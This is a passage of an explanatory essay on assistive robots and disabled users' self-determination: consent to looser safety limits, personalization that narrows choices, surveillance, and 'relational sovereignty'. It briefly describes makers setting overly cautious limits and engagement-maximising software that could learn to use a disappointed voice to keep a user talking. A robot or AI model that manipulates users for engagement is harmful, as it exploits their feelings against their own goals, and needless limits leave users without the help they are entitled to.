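But makers, like caregivers with a veto, can be too cautious, because they may be sued over an injury but lose nothing when Helen's soup goes cold. A maker should therefore have to explain what each limit protects against. If its only concern is that it can't verify who is asking to raise the limit, a technician's visit might solve the problem better than a lower speed for everyone.

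### When consent can justify loosening a limit

A user's consent matters most when no one else is at risk. If Helen wants her feeding robot to bring the fork toward her at 15 centimetres per second, only she benefits from the quicker meal and only she risks a sore lip. Non-disabled adults accept greater risks for smaller benefits, so her preference is a good reason to consider a higher speed limit for her.

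She would need to know what she was agreeing to, though, and a risk that sounds negligible for one meal can add up over years. Suppose the higher speed caused a minor injury in one meal in 10,000. At two meals a day, she would eat 7,300 meals in ten years, and her chance of at least one injury would be about 52% (1 − 0.9999⁷³⁰⁰). She might accept those odds for a bruise but not for a broken tooth.

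Nobody can give a user of a feeding robot a reliable figure for the risk of a faster fork, because researchers have observed too few meals. She can still consent to that risk if the maker admits that it is uncertain. But agreeing to a faster fork doesn't mean she has agreed to a faulty emergency stop. If the maker loosened the rule that the arm must halt when its sensors fail, she would face more danger with no benefit to offset it.

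Helen's consent can't cover risks to other people. Martin could agree to sit near a faster arm, but a care-home resident walking down a corridor hasn't agreed to the risk of being hit by a wheelchair coming round the corner. The limits that protect that resident should stay in place whatever the driver wants, as the stopping distance did in the wheelchair trials.

However, "harm to others" can be interpreted too broadly. If Helen is injured, Martin will worry and may have to nurse her. If that were enough to give him control, she could make very few decisions for herself. Skiers' relatives also care for them when they break a leg, but that doesn't entitle the relatives to forbid skiing. A caregiver who risks a back injury each time they lift someone off the floor has a stronger claim than one who would only worry. Even then, the caregiver should be given better equipment or allowed to refuse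 a particular lift before being given control over the user's settings.

Some risks fall on users who can't perceive them. Helen wouldn't feel the arm pressing on her thigh, and some people with swallowing problems inhale food without coughing. Helen can understand the danger to her thigh as well as anyone, so she can agree to it in advance. But she wouldn't feel the pain that lets most people notice when it is happening and change their minds.

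The Örebro foreman gave his workers another way to detect the danger, and a robot could do the same with a pressure sensor and an alarm. If the alarm is reliable and Helen can respond to it, her consent could justify a looser limit. Without such an alarm, the fixed limit protects her in place of the missing sensation, and her agreement doesn't replace that protection. If she can't perceive a danger and nobody has told her about it, she hasn't consented to it.

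### How personalization can erode self-determination

A robot can also weaken self-determination without blocking any choice. Andriella and colleagues worry about robots that anticipate what users want, act before they ask and hide options they are unlikely to choose. Users may gradually hand over more decisions and lose skills or confidence. If the robot then breaks or its maker withdraws it, they may no longer be able to manage without it. The robot's own performance measures may not reveal the problem, because a user who gives fewer commands looks satisfied. To detect this, researchers would have to track users' skills and confidence over time.

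One cited case is an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without a Paro robot seal. This is weak evidence of harm, since many people sleep badly without their pets. The worry about lost skills applies less to Helen, who couldn't feed herself before she had her feeding arm, than to someone who can still make tea slowly but whose robot has learned to make it first.

Stereotypes can also become self-confirming. Suppose María's robot infers from her age and her stroke that she likes simple choices, so it offers her only two lunches. She picks one each day, and the software counts every pick as evidence for that inference. Its predictions are accurate, but, as with Helen's cup, the robot has never tried the alternatives. Andriella and colleagues recommend outside audits as well as exploration. They add that some people, including some autistic children, find unpredictable behaviour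 distressing, so a robot should introduce new options gradually.

Personalization can make a robot more persuasive. Andriella argues that influence can be acceptable if it is open, serves the user's own goals and leaves room for an informed refusal. It becomes manipulation when it exploits people's thoughts or feelings mainly to serve the aims of the system or its designer. A robot may remind María that she wanted to walk to the shop by spring, but if it has learned that she gives in to a disappointed voice, it shouldn't use one to keep her talking. Software that maximises engagement could start using that voice without any designer intending it.

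Surveillance is harder to separate from good care. Helen may agree to a camera that locates her mouth without realising that software could also infer from months of footage that she is chewing more slowly. The camera may also film her dinner guests, who haven't agreed to it. They may guess at her condition when they see the arm offer unusually small bites.

But the inference about Helen's chewing could save her life if her swallowing has got worse. Banning all such inferences would protect her privacy but make her less safe. It would be better for Helen to decide in advance whether the robot may look for such changes, to be the first to hear about any it finds, and to choose who else is told.

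Most of these are plausible mechanisms rather than measured effects of living with an assistive robot. Andriella and colleagues draw partly on research into other technologies and on debates among 16 experts. They suggest that researchers have studied the benefits of personalization more than its risks. They also worry that a robot may treat a person as a profile to optimize, even when the profile is accurate, but acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of this.

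### Who sets the terms

People can come to depend too much on robots or caregivers, but Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, reject the goal of having disabled people need as little help as possible. They analysed 90 papers on the social side of assistive technology and found that disabled people wanted both more individual control and more collective support, often in the same situation. In one of the studies, a smartwatch system meant to make children more independent reduced their parents' involvement, even when the children preferred to work with their parents.

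In one project, people who stutter helped design tools for video meetings. They wanted control over when to disclose their stutter, but also an "I'm not done" signal and a delay before fluent speakers could speak again. The signal and the delay work only if other people in the meeting change their behaviour too.

Jang and colleagues argue that what matters is who sets the terms of assistance. They use "relational sovereignty" for a disabled person's recognised authority to choose when to act alone, when to rely on others, and under what conditions. Helen might use the arm at lunch and ask Martin to feed her on Sundays because she enjoys it. Both arrangements respect her authority. But if an agency cut her paid care because she could now "feed herself", she would have less control over her life, even though she would formally count as more independent.

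Their analysis is based on 90 papers, not a survey of users. They chose these papers from a set of 605 partly for what the papers could show about independence and interdependence, so it isn't surprising that the tension between the two appears throughout. The principle that the disabled person should set the terms also doesn't settle every household dispute. Brenda and Brian Marquis are both disabled, so the principle doesn't determine whose terms govern the robot in their living room.

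Users may still be able to influence the limits that no individual should be able to lift. One user can't waive a rule that protects a stranger in a corridor, but disabled people can help makers and standards bodies decide where to set such rules and what evidence would justify an exception. Otherwise, people who have never needed a robot's help to eat will mostly decide how much risk is prudent for those who do.
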